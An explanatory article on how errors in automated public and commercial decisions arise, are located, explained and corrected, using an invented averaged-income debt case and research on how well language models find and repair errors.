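# Correcting errors in automated decisions without replacing the whole decision process

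## How an automated decision goes wrong and what can be done about it

An automated decision is one that a computer makes, or helps an official make, about a person or an organisation. Public bodies use automated decisions for welfare, housing and immigration, banks use them for credit, and employers use them for hiring. The program may follow rules that somebody wrote, use a statistical model that learned patterns from earlier cases, or use a language model that reads the file and drafts an answer. All of these get some cases wrong. The organisation can often correct an error without replacing the whole process, by pointing out the mistake, redoing one step, giving the case to somebody else, or fixing the faulty rule.

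An automated decision system consists of the rules, models, data, staff and procedures that together turn a case into a decision, wholly or partly by machine. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) defines the process about as broadly because problems often start outside the model, in the purpose somebody chose for it or in the assumptions of the people who designed and use it. An agency that inspects only its software can miss these problems.

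### The parts of a decision

A simple decision starts with data, such as an annual income record from the tax office. The decision-maker (an official, a program, a model, or some combination) uses the data to make findings, which are statements about the case that it treats as true, such as that the claimant lives alone or earned a certain amount in the first half of May. A rule or a model turns the findings into an outcome, such as an amount of money or a refusal. A notice then informs the person of the outcome and, ideally, the reasons. In longer decisions, the outcome of one step serves as data for the next.

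Data and findings are easy to confuse, and an invented case shows why they should be kept separate. A claimant earns 26,000 in a year, at 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, and claims benefit only for the other 13, when she has no income. The benefit is 700 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each unit of income above 600. Since she has no income in the fortnights she claims for, the agency correctly pays her the full amount, 13 × 700 = 9,100. A program later checks those payments against the tax record in six steps.

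| Step | What the program produces | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | The right person | The same |
| 2. Household | Lives alone, so the full rate is 700 | The same |
| 3. Income per fortnight | 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 | 0 in every fortnight she claimed for |
| 4. Entitlement and debt | 700 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 600) = 500, so a debt of 13 × 200 = 2,600 | Entitlement of 700, no debt |
| 5. Penalty of 10% | 260 | None |
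| 6. Notice | A demand for 2,860 | Nothing to demand |

The tax record is correct. So is the 50-cent rule, and the program applies it without a slip. The false item is the finding in step 3, and everything from step 4 onwards depends on it. (The averaging resembles that of Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated.)

The averaging error can go in either direction. If she had claimed for all 26 fortnights, her true entitlement would still be 9,100, because the benefit falls to zero at an income of 2,000. The program would calculate 26 × 500 = 13,000 and report no debt. For somebody who earns 1,000 every fortnight, the program gets the right answer, so testing it only on people with steady wages would not reveal the error.

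### Kinds of error

*Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) uses an existing legal scheme that sorts mistakes into three kinds: illegality (the agency had no power to decide as it did), maladministration (delay, lost files, neglect) and substantive mistake (a legally valid decision that gets the facts wrong, for instance by miscalculating somebody's income). These categories help a person work out whether to go to a court, an ombudsman or a tribunal, but identifying the step in the decision process where the error arose is more useful for choosing a correction.

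In an error of input, the data are wrong or missing. In 2021 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) discovered that many people, mostly older women, had not received their full state pension. On Alshehri's account, this happened because nobody had kept their records up to date. In an error of finding, the decision-maker draws a false conclusion from sound data, as in step 3 above.

An error of rule is a mistake in the instruction that turns findings into outcomes. Alshehri describes *Johnson*, an English case from 2019 in which four women with steady wages received Universal Credit, a British benefit that a program calculates monthly. Because of how the program assigned wages to months, their pay dates sometimes put two wage payments in one assessment period and none in another, so their benefit rose and fell although their circumstances had not changed.

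The invented case falls into two of these categories, as cases often do. The finding about the claimant's income is false because somebody instructed the program to divide by 26. Correcting only the finding leaves that instruction in place.

Errors of model need separate treatment, because a model can be wrong about a person even when it isn't broken. In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, Williams gives the example of a simple classifier that has to pick out the suns from a set of 14 suns and 9 lightning bolts. It labels seven shapes as suns, four of them correctly. Its sensitivity (the share of suns it catches) is 4/14, its precision (the share of its "sun" labels that are right) is 4/7, and its overall accuracy, counting the six bolts it correctly rejects, is 10/23. If the suns were overpaid claimants, three of the seven people the model flagged would owe nothing,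 and it would miss ten who did owe something. Which failure is worse depends on the use. Williams points out that misses may matter more than false alarms in cancer screening, but false alarms arguably matter more for an agency that sends out debt notices.

Each of the three wrongly flagged people needs a correction, but their cases alone don't show whether the model needs one. Even a much better classifier would produce some false alarms in normal operation. An error rate higher than its users accepted, or errors that fall mainly on one group, would count against the model. Alshehri cites a test of three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, where the error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and was lower for everyone else.

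A decision can involve an error of procedure even when its outcome is right. *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024), by a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that an English court reviewing an official's decision mostly leaves the merits alone and examines whether the decision-maker had the power to decide, followed a fair procedure, considered the relevant matters and stayed within the range of reasonable answers. Where an agency invites a person to comment before it decides, fairness can require it to disclose the gist of what counts against them. In the invented case, one line would have been enough ("we have counted 1,000 of income in each fortnight"), because the claimant could have replied with her payslips before any debt existed. Step 5 may contain a second procedural fault if the law reserves the penalty for people who misreported their income, because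 the penalty then required a finding that she had done so, and nobody checked.

### One case or many

A clerk who types 62,000 instead of 26,000 harms one person, while an instruction to average earnings quickly harms every claimant with uneven earnings whose claims fall in the lean months. Sales regards this as a difficulty for courts, which deal with individual claimants and, in England, have no formal procedure for examining cases that share an algorithm as a group.

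Shared errors can also occur without a computer. Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for people who look after somebody for at least 35 hours a week and earn less than a weekly limit. From April 2015 to September 2025, the guidance on averaging irregular earnings misstated the law, and carers ran up debts as a result. DWP's *Govt. Response to the IR Carers Allowance* accepts that the guidance was incorrect and refers to it as internal guidance for decision makers, so the fault lay in instructions to human staff. According to DWP's *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*, the department will review over 200,000 cases and expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers, roughly one case in eight. The wrong guidance left most people's debts correct, just as averaging does no harm to people with steady earnings, so the department has to review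 all the cases to find the debts that need correcting.

Some technologies make it easier than others to tell whether an error affects many cases or only one. In a program with written rules, a reader who finds the faulty line knows that it applies to every similar case, but a learned model has no such line. Sales expects that bias in an opaque system may stay hidden until the system has made enough decisions for a pattern to show, by which time many people will already have received those decisions.

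### Five responses

Targeted feedback means telling the same decision-maker which part of its decision was wrong, and usually why, before it continues or decides again. Here, someone would tell the agency's system that its income finding is wrong for the 13 fortnights and supply the payslips. This helps only if the system can accept fortnightly figures.

In a partial re-decision, the decision-maker redoes only the faulty step and whatever depends on it. The agency would leave identity and household unchanged, enter 0 for income, and rerun steps 4 to 6, which would remove the 2,860.

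In remittal, a reviewer sets the decision aside and returns the case for a new decision, often by a different decision-maker. A new official would have a fair chance of noticing the claimant's payslips, but could also average the annual figure again.

A reviewer with the legal power may prefer substitution, which means replacing the decision with their own. A tribunal would find for itself that the claimant had no income in the fortnights she claimed for, and rule that she owes nothing.

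The remaining response is to repair the system by changing the rule, model, data source or staff guidance that produced the error. Here, programmers would remove the division by 26 and make the program use actual pay dates. That would protect future claimants, but this claimant would still face a demand for 2,860 until somebody also reopened her case.

### Three standards

The obvious test of a correction is whether it produces the right amount, but a correction can pass that test and still do badly on three others.

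Cobbe and colleagues take their account of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In this account, an actor (a person or body) must explain its decision to a forum (a court, a regulator, a parliament, the public) that can question the explanation and impose consequences. With automated decisions, it is often difficult to identify the actor. A manager commissioned the income checker, a developer wrote the averaging step, and an official sent the notice, possibly without knowing about the averaging. Sales mentions policy proposals to name a human official who answers for every decision, automated or not, but doubts that practice always matches them.

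A process is reviewable if it leaves enough information for an outsider to check whether it was lawful and correct. Too many logs can overwhelm a reviewer. Cobbe and colleagues ask for records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. A file that contains only "income: 1,000 per fortnight" fails this test, but it would pass with one more line showing the annual figure and the division.

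Traceability of reasons means being able to follow each part of the outcome back to the evidence and the rule that produced it at the time. Similarly, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given moment. The trail may have to span more than one organisation. The claimant's starts at the tax office and ends at the benefit agency, so she would need a record that covers both. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of a social network's recommendation software, credits Singh, Cobbe and Norval with the term "decision provenance" for such records.

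A complete trail does not prove that the decision was right. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a software engineering paper, makes this point about the technical standards. Their definitions of traceability come close to implying that a traceable result is justified, but the linked records contain no assessment of whether it is. In the invented case, every link holds from 260 back to 2,600, 500, 1,000 and 26,000 ÷ 26, but the claimant owes nothing.

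### When to replace the whole process

Sometimes none of the five responses is enough. The agency may have had no legal power to automate the decision, which Sales treats as the question any public body should ask before it starts. The law may also require an official to weigh individual circumstances that the program cannot take into account. If nobody can explain how the system works, Sales suggests that courts may have to presume the decision was unlawful and require a human official to make it again. In other cases, the dispute is about the system's basic purpose. The Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that gave each visa application a risk rating, and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaigning charity, argued that it discriminated against certain nationalities. Rating one applicant more carefully would not have answered that objection. In 2020 the charity announced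 that the Home Office would stop using the tool.

One argument against replacing the whole process is that it discards the parts that worked. Scrapping the income checker would cancel the false debt, but it would also discard a sound identity check, a sound household check and correct results for everybody with steady pay. The replacement will also make mistakes. If it is a human office, it will be prone to the human failings Williams lists, which include hunches, prejudice, inconsistency and moods that depend on how a favourite football team did. English judges have declared that the law must prevail even if chaos results, but Sales finds it hard to identify a case in which a court granted a remedy while expecting chaos. He thinks courts may have to devise orders that do justice between the parties, give the authority time to fix the fault, and avoid scrapping an expensive system that generally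 works.

Re-deciding old cases costs money even when the decision system stays in place. The government set aside £75m over three financial years for the Carer's Allowance exercise, a minister told UK Parliament (2026) on 13 April 2026, the day the exercise began. That is about £375 for each of the 200,000 cases, or £3,000 for each of the 25,000 carers whose debts should change. Six months later, another minister's written answer, *Carer's Allowance* (UK Parliament, 2026), explained how the department communicates with people still waiting for reassessment.

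## Finding where the decision went wrong

To correct part of a decision, a reviewer has to know which part is wrong. In the averaged-income case above, a reviewer who notices only that nobody checked whether the claimant misreported her income will cancel the penalty of 260, but the claimant will still owe 2,600. A reviewer who blames the 50-cent rule may ask programmers to change a rule that works. To remove the whole demand, the reviewer has to trace the error back to step 3, where the program divided her annual income by 26.

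A reviewer can remit a case to a new official on suspicion alone, without knowing what went wrong. But if nobody has identified the averaging as the fault, the new official may find "income: 1,000 per fortnight" in the file and treat it as a fact.

When several steps are wrong, researchers who study language-model agents (programs in which one or more language models work through a task in many steps) usually look for the earliest one. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the "decisive error step" as the earliest critical error that causes the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) adds the condition that the run could have succeeded without that one error. It also instructs the model searching for the error to ignore later steps that only repeat or amplify an earlier mistake.

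By that test, step 3 is the decisive error, and it carries through steps 4 to 6. The test works well for fixing one case but less well for listing the system's faults. The unchecked penalty in step 5 no longer affects this claimant once her debt is removed, but the same fault will affect the next claimant who really was overpaid.

### The records each stage should leave

The reviewability framework of Cobbe and colleagues divides an automated decision process into four stages and twelve steps, and sets out what a later reviewer would need to know about each step. Much of the review doesn't require understanding the model. To check whether a decision was based on relevant and accurate information, a reviewer can look at the factors the designer selected, the input data, and the output an official relied on.

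| Stage and steps | Records to keep | What they could reveal in the income case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning: problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The system's aim, the process it replaces, the risks somebody assessed, contracts and acceptance tests | Whether anybody asked if an annual figure can prove fortnightly income, and whether officials used to ask for payslips |
| Model building: data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the data came from, how developers transformed them, which stand-ins they chose and why, test results | That the average stands in for real fortnightly income, and whether the test cases included uneven earnings |
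| Decision-making: deployment, use, consequences | Manuals, staff training, inputs and outputs, the software version, what the official saw, what happened next | That 26,000 went in and 1,000 came out, and that the penalty and notice followed |
| Investigation: audit, disclosure | Who checked what, what they found and changed, what the organisation released and to whom | Whether an earlier audit found the averaging fault, and what the agency did about it |

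The averaging belongs under pre-processing. Cobbe and colleagues treat the choice of a proxy (something easy to measure that stands in for what matters) as a human decision that needs a record, such as using a student's grade average to represent success. Dividing annual income by 26 is a similar shortcut, and a note explaining the choice would lead a reviewer almost directly to the fault. The income checker has no training step because people wrote its rules. For a learned model, the training records should include the methods the developers discarded and the settings they used, so that a reviewer can partly reconstruct the model.

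The framework calls for a record of what actually happens at the decision-making stage, which may differ from what the manual prescribes. Suppose the manual requires an official to consider each debt before the notice goes out. A log showing only four seconds between calculation and notice would suggest that the official did not consider the debt. Partial records can mislead, because if the file contains only an official's approval, the error looks like that official's mistake.

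Commissioning records matter most when an outside company built the system, because the contract may determine whether a reviewer can see the calculation. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes the case of twelve teachers in Houston, whose school district used a private company's statistical method to evaluate teachers and dismiss some of them. The company treated its source code and methodology as trade secrets. The teachers and their union persuaded a court that this violated their right to due process, because they lacked the information to challenge the dismissals meaningfully.

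Even with a complete record of the program, a reviewer may not be able to find where a decision went wrong. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues argue in *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) that the reviewer also needs the "state of the world" at the time of the decision and the version of the system then in use. Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing program raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Airlines sell similar seats in price tiers and open a more expensive tier when the cheaper one is full. The German competition authority cleared Lufthansa, which showed that its cheap tiers had sold out and that prices within each tier were comparable to those of earlier years. Nobody could have established this from the program's code, because it depended on when the seats sold.

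One proposal is that organisations write down checkable rules in advance and test a contested decision against them. For the income checker, one such rule might be "count a wage only in the fortnight in which the employer paid it", which the program violated 13 times. The weakness is that the organisation writes the rules. An agency that believed averaging was lawful would have written a rule that permitted it, and the decision would have passed the test.

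### What the affected person can detect

The claimant will probably not see most of these records. She may receive a statement of reasons, a counterfactual explanation or an extract from a log, and her chances of finding the error depend a good deal on which one she gets.

Under Australian administrative law, according to Lyons and colleagues, a person entitled to appeal can request a statement of reasons that sets out the findings on material questions of fact, the evidence for them, and the reasons for the decision. In the income case, the finding would be "1,000 in each of 13 fortnights" and the evidence would be "a tax record of 26,000 for the year". The claimant knows the finding is false, and anybody can see the evidence doesn't establish it. A shorter notice that gave only the reason ("your income was above the limit") would hide both problems.

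A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would change if some of the inputs were different, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been 5,000 higher. These explanations are easy to produce and read, but they may not expose an error. The income checker would report no debt for an annual income of 15,600 or less, because 15,600 ÷ 26 = 600. So the agency could truthfully tell the claimant, "Had your annual income been 15,600 or less, you would owe nothing." She earned 26,000, so she would probably conclude that the debt was correct. The agency could also describe the same calculation by telling her, "Had your income been 600 or less in each fortnight you claimed for, you would owe nothing." She had no income in those fortnights, so she would notice the mistake at once.

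Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, find the same difficulty with errors outside the model's logic. In their example, Aisha's mortgage application fails because the bank's system overstates her debt-to-income ratio. The cause could be a clerical slip, outdated data or a wrong formula. An explanation that mentioned the ratio would alert her, but the bank can't know in advance that she needs that explanation. They recommend asking applicants to confirm that their records are correct, which they say guarantees that any input error will come to light. That seems too strong, because the income claimant would have confirmed her annual income, which was right. She also needed to see the figure the program had derived from it, just as Aisha would need to see the ratio itself if the formula was wrong.

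Errors inside the model are also difficult to expose because many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and most don't help find the error. An employer's model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same qualifications. Somebody has to test both changes together to discover this. With ten characteristics that the employer isn't allowed to use, each with one alternative value, there are 1,023 possible combinations of changes. The organisation also has an incentive to choose explanations that don't embarrass it.

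Sometimes the affected person has to supply information missing from the model. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model flags as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The prediction is plausible because vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, which tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The explanation "if you were not vegan, you would not be at high risk" helps him only if he knows enough about iron and thalassemia to see why it is wrong in his case.

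They suggest letting people put several questions to the model, with help from a case worker. The number of questions would need a limit, because repeated queries can expose private data or allow somebody to reconstruct the model. A few would be enough for the income claimant. She could enter the same annual income but move her wages to different months. The program would either calculate a debt of 2,860 every time or have nowhere to enter the dates, and either result would show that it doesn't account for when people earn their money. This wouldn't prove what she owes, but Huang and Grote require only that the information show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

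A log would show the claimant the figure 26,000, a division by 26, a result of 1,000 and a version number. A programmer would probably find the fault faster from this log than from a statement of reasons, but the claimant might take longer. The version number also lets an investigator identify every other case that went through the same calculation. Lyons and colleagues warn that reviews of individual decisions may miss systemic faults, and suggest that third-party audits may be better at finding them.

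### Errors of omission

Some errors are hard to find because they consist of something missing. James Bryan Williams's *From Process to Evidence* (2026) studies the New York court system's rules for people who use AI to prepare legal documents. It distinguishes errors of commission, which are present in the output, from errors of omission, which are not. A lawyer can catch an invented case citation, which is an error of commission, by looking the case up. But if the tool missed a binding precedent or left out an important fact, nothing in the document shows the omission, so the careful review that New York's model rule calls for won't reveal it. Williams concludes that the only way to find such an error is to redo the work.

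The missing payslips are an omission of this type. The agency's log of all six steps could be perfect and still omit them, because they were never an input to the program. The claimant can supply them only if she learns that they matter.

Where the law specifies what a complete decision must contain, reviewers can use a checklist to find some omissions without redoing the work. A checklist for penalties could catch the gap in step 5, but it wouldn't help them find a precedent that nobody knew about.

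James Bryan Williams contrasts drafting with the software that lawyers use to sort documents before a trial. That software works through a fixed set, so lawyers can estimate what share of the relevant documents it found. They can't make the same estimate for a newly drafted document, because there is no fixed set to check it against. An agency that has issued thousands of decisions is in a better position to measure omissions than a lawyer with one brief, because it can decide a random sample of cases again from scratch and count how often the program left something out. This would also begin to fill a gap Williams identifies in research on legal AI, where studies count how often tools fail but don't measure how likely people are to notice.

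### How well language models find errors

If people struggle to find errors, an organisation might ask a language model to look for them. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as reviewers of Chinese criminal judgments. Its dataset contains 8,700 annotated judgments, each with a single defendant. The researchers altered some of them to introduce six types of error: a wrong charge, a missing charge, a prison term outside the legal limits, a term that ignored factors such as mitigating circumstances, a fine outside a fixed range, and a fine outside a range that depends on the sum of money involved. Each model had to detect whether a judgment contained an error, classify the error as one of charge, prison term or fine, and correct it.

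| Model | Detection accuracy | Classification accuracy | Correction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3% | 93.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0% | 94.8% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4% | 89.4% | 50.9% |
| LawLLM-7B, a small legal model | 26.3% | 39.9% | 31.3% |

The models were much better at noticing an error than at correcting it. They could usually replace a wrong charge but struggled to add a missing one. They also had particular trouble with fines that depend on the sum involved.

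In a further test, Qwen3-Max detected errors more accurately when it had written reasons to check, even flawed ones. Its accuracy was 91.8% when it was given only the facts and the judgment. Adding the court's original, sound reasoning raised this to 97.1%, and adding reasoning that the researchers had corrupted along with the judgment raised it to 94.6%. Adding the text of the relevant laws lowered the scores slightly.

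On 150 cases, human reviewers beat Qwen3-Max at classification (100 against 92.0) and correction (70.1 against 53.8). These are macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity and give each category equal weight. If every case in the sample contained an error, the highest possible detection score was 50, so the scores of 49.5 for humans and 48.5 for the model would be nearly perfect. The greater limitation is that researchers planted the errors, while the mistakes in real appeals are often open to argument.

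An older experiment produced almost the opposite pattern. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step answers by Google's PaLM 2 model to puzzles in logic, arithmetic and sorting. They asked five models to name the first wrong step. GPT-4 did best, succeeding 52.9% of the time, although people without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location and had it redo the answer from that step. It repaired between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, and spoiled up to 11% of its right ones. Restarting from a random step repaired only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers.

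Knowing the error's location clearly helped, though most wrong answers stayed wrong. In a simulation, corrections generally gained more than they lost once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time, but no model in the study was that accurate overall. The results differ from those on AR-Bench because Li and colleagues asked models to choose among three parts of a short judgment, while Tyen and colleagues asked for the exact step, which is much harder.

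Later work suggests that models still have difficulty locating the exact error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate the mistake in a student's solution even when they can consult the correct one. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave models the transcripts of failed agent runs and asked which step caused the failure. On short runs, which averaged 9 steps, GPT-5.6 Terra did best with 52.4%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 50.8%. On runs that averaged 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 39.3%, and Opus 5 scored 35.7%. Judging by the percentages, the test sets contained only 63 and 28 runs, so Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by a single run.

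Opus 5 did far better at naming the agent responsible, scoring 82.1% on the long runs. That may be enough to be useful to an organisation. If a model can trace the fault to the income module or the penalty module, a human reviewer knows where to look, even if the model can't identify the line.

Part of the difficulty may be that a model's answers leave out information it holds internally. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small models, and these classifiers identified the faulty step much more often than the models' own answers did (47.6% against 14.3% for one model on short runs). The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on labelled failures from the same collection. Such labels are scarce. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a program can often detect that a run failed, but locating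 the decisive error requires costly expert annotation.

Better records may also help locate errors. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, TraceElephant, as evidence that having complete execution traces can help substantially.

### What the law requires organisations to record and explain

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider, which develops the system, is responsible for this. Under Article 26, the deployer, which uses the system, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short when errors take years to discover, as with the faulty Carer's Allowance guidance. Article 12 ties logging to detecting risks and monitoring the system, and sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a log could probably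 comply without showing how the program derived a particular finding.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. These systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The income checker may still fall outside the Act, because the recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, even though such software can do as much damage as a learned model.

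The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers listed uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, so Article 12 applies to those systems from then. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to apply from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the classification rules do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before then.

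The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

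The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells a person how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. Such an explanation can be accurate and still hide the error, as a sentence about annual income would in the income case. The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" is more useful to the claimant because it should cover the division by 26. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

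## Telling the same decision-maker what was wrong

Once a reviewer has found the error, the least disruptive correction is to tell the decision-maker about it. The message can be short, but its content matters a lot. In the averaged-income case, the reviewer could stop at any row of this table or go on to the next.

| What the feedback adds | Example |
|---|---|
| Rejection | "We do not accept the demand for 2,860. Decide again." |
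| Location | "The error is in step 3, income per fortnight." |
| Observed fault | "You found an income of 1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed for. Her payslips show no wages in any of them." |
| Right alternative | "Enter 0 for those 13 fortnights." |
| Rationale | "A wage counts only in the fortnight in which the employer paid it." |

A human official could act on any of these messages, but the income checker couldn't because it has no field for fortnightly income. A language model can take them all as input because they are text, but it may not use them well.

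### How a language model takes in feedback

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates the probability of each possible next token from the text so far, called the context, and from its weights, the numbers its developer set during training. Feedback changes the context but not the weights. The software that runs the model, often called the harness, adds the reviewer's message to the context, usually after the rejected answer, and the model calculates the probabilities again.

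The correction lasts only as long as the message stays in the context. The next claimant's case starts without it, so the model may average her income too, unless somebody also uses the feedback to change the system. Even with the message in the context, the model may not follow it, because everything else there, including the rejected answer, also affects the probabilities of its output.

### Which part of the feedback helps

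*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared four kinds of feedback on 50 small text-adventure games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands. A validator (an ordinary program) then ran the plan and reported any command the game did not allow. The model had four attempts at each game.

| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
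|---|---|---|
| The validator's ordinary error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command, in labelled fields | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork from it, but the chest was already open. The ordinary message was only that the command was not admissible. The fullest feedback also listed the 12 commands the game would accept at that point, including one to take the spork from the chest. The model dropped the faulty command and won.

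Nearly all the improvement came from the list of alternatives. Prose worked about as well as labelled fields, although the models needed slightly fewer attempts with the fields. Extra attempts did not make up for missing information. On 15 of the games, with the ordinary message, Qwen won four and Llama won two whether they had four attempts or eight.

The comparison shows only that restating the error's location in a tidier form adds little. The ordinary message in the chest example already gave the number of the faulty command, and every retry included the rejected plan. The results are therefore consistent with the PaLM 2 experiment of Tyen and colleagues, where knowing the location clearly helped.

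A validator can list the alternatives in a game because the game allows a limited number of commands. An agency could list the fortnights a wage might belong to, but it would struggle to list every acceptable way to judge whether a claimant is telling the truth. Feedback also depends on detecting the error. When Ray and Goyal gave Qwen 15 programming tasks and let the validator run one test on each, all 15 answers passed, so the harness sent no feedback even though one answer was wrong.

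### An audit of feedback on clinical decisions

Unlike a game that ends within a few moves, many real cases keep producing new evidence, and the decision-maker has to keep deciding after the correction. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 300 medical cases: 96 heart patients from a Chinese hospital, 96 from an American hospital database, and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. They divided each case into checkpoints, and at each one an AI system saw only the evidence available at that point. It then proposed diagnoses, tests and treatments, and recommended whether to send the patient home. The seven systems ranged from GPT-5.6 Sol to a small medical model, and their output didn't affect anyone's care.

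Checking only the final diagnosis would have missed many errors. In the hospital cases, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, most often because the system left out something urgent.

To test feedback, the researchers took each run up to its first actionable error. This was the first decision before the final one that a judge model had rated as unacceptable or potentially unsafe, or that relied on an invented or not yet available fact. They froze the run at that point and continued it in four versions, each for two more checkpoints:

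- One version received no feedback.
- Another received a bare rejection, which told the system that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider.
- Another received a structured correction, with the problem, the corrected action, the clinical rationale, acceptable next actions and a retraction of any false facts.
- The last received the same correction as ordinary prose.

A language model drafted the corrections from the evidence available when the error occurred. For 150 of these errors, three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated all four versions without knowing which feedback each had received. Senior physicians settled the wide disagreements. The versions were identical up to the error, so the feedback probably caused any consistent difference between them.

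| Outcome | Bare rejection | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next checkpoint | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Defensible recovery at the next checkpoint | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints | 19.7% | 30.2% |

With no feedback, the systems resolved 24.0% of the errors, presumably because new test results sometimes corrected them. Telling a system only that it was wrong therefore achieved almost nothing. Chen and colleagues point out that many organisations meet their duty of human oversight by letting someone accept or reject an output. Rejecting an output can stop a bad decision from taking effect, but in this experiment it did not help the system find a better one. Format again made little difference, as the prose correction resolved 72.6% of the errors.

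### Resolved, defensible and safe

The audit uses three measures of success, each stricter than the one before. An error is resolved if it no longer appears at the next checkpoint. A defensible recovery also requires the whole next decision to fall within reasonable practice and contain nothing that could cause moderate or severe harm. A safe recovery further requires that no new potentially unsafe problem appears by the second checkpoint.

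After a structured correction, the system resolved 73.6% of errors, but only 39.6% of runs reached a safe recovery. The 34-point gap consists of the 21.4% of runs in which the system fixed the original error but then produced a new, potentially unsafe problem, and the 12.6% in which it fixed the error but its next decision was still not defensible.

Almost all of the drop from 56.0% (defensible) to 39.6% (safe) must come from the second checkpoint, because a defensible recovery already excludes potentially unsafe elements at the first. A reviewer who checked only the first decision after the correction would have counted those runs as successes.

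In the income case, the error would be resolved once the program entered 0 for the 13 fortnights. The recovery would be defensible if the debt, the penalty and the notice disappeared as well, and safe if the claimant's later payments were also right. An agency that wants more control over those later steps can restart the process from a verified point, which the next section covers.

### Why new errors follow a correction

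New problems were 10.5 percentage points more common after a structured correction than after a bare rejection. The 95% interval is 1.9 to 19.1, so the true difference could be small. Structured correction was still much better overall, because it produced almost four times as many defensible recoveries.

Chen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the increase. A correction reflects the evidence available at the time of the error, but the system keeps applying it after new results have changed that evidence. In support, they report that claims unsupported by the latest evidence made up 21.0% of the new problems after a structured correction and 13.0% after a bare rejection. Faulty corrections explain little of the increase, since the annotators judged that only 9.0% of the corrections introduced a risk of their own.

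Those shares account for only part of the increase. They correspond to about 6.3 runs in 100 after a structured correction (21.0% of 30.2) and 2.6 in 100 after a bare rejection (13.0% of 19.7). The difference of about 3.7 is roughly a third of the 10.5-point increase. Chen and colleagues present their explanation as a pattern in the data, not a proven cause, and accept that some new problems are unrelated to the correction. Another possible explanation is that a system that changes course makes more new decisions and gets some of them wrong.

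The benefit claimant could suffer from an outdated correction too. Suppose a language model handles her case and the reviewer writes, "Treat her income as 0." That is right for the 13 fortnights in dispute, but if she then starts a job while the message is still in the context, the model may keep entering 0, and she would build up a real debt. The reviewer could avoid this by specifying those fortnights, or by stating the rule that a wage counts when the employer pays it.

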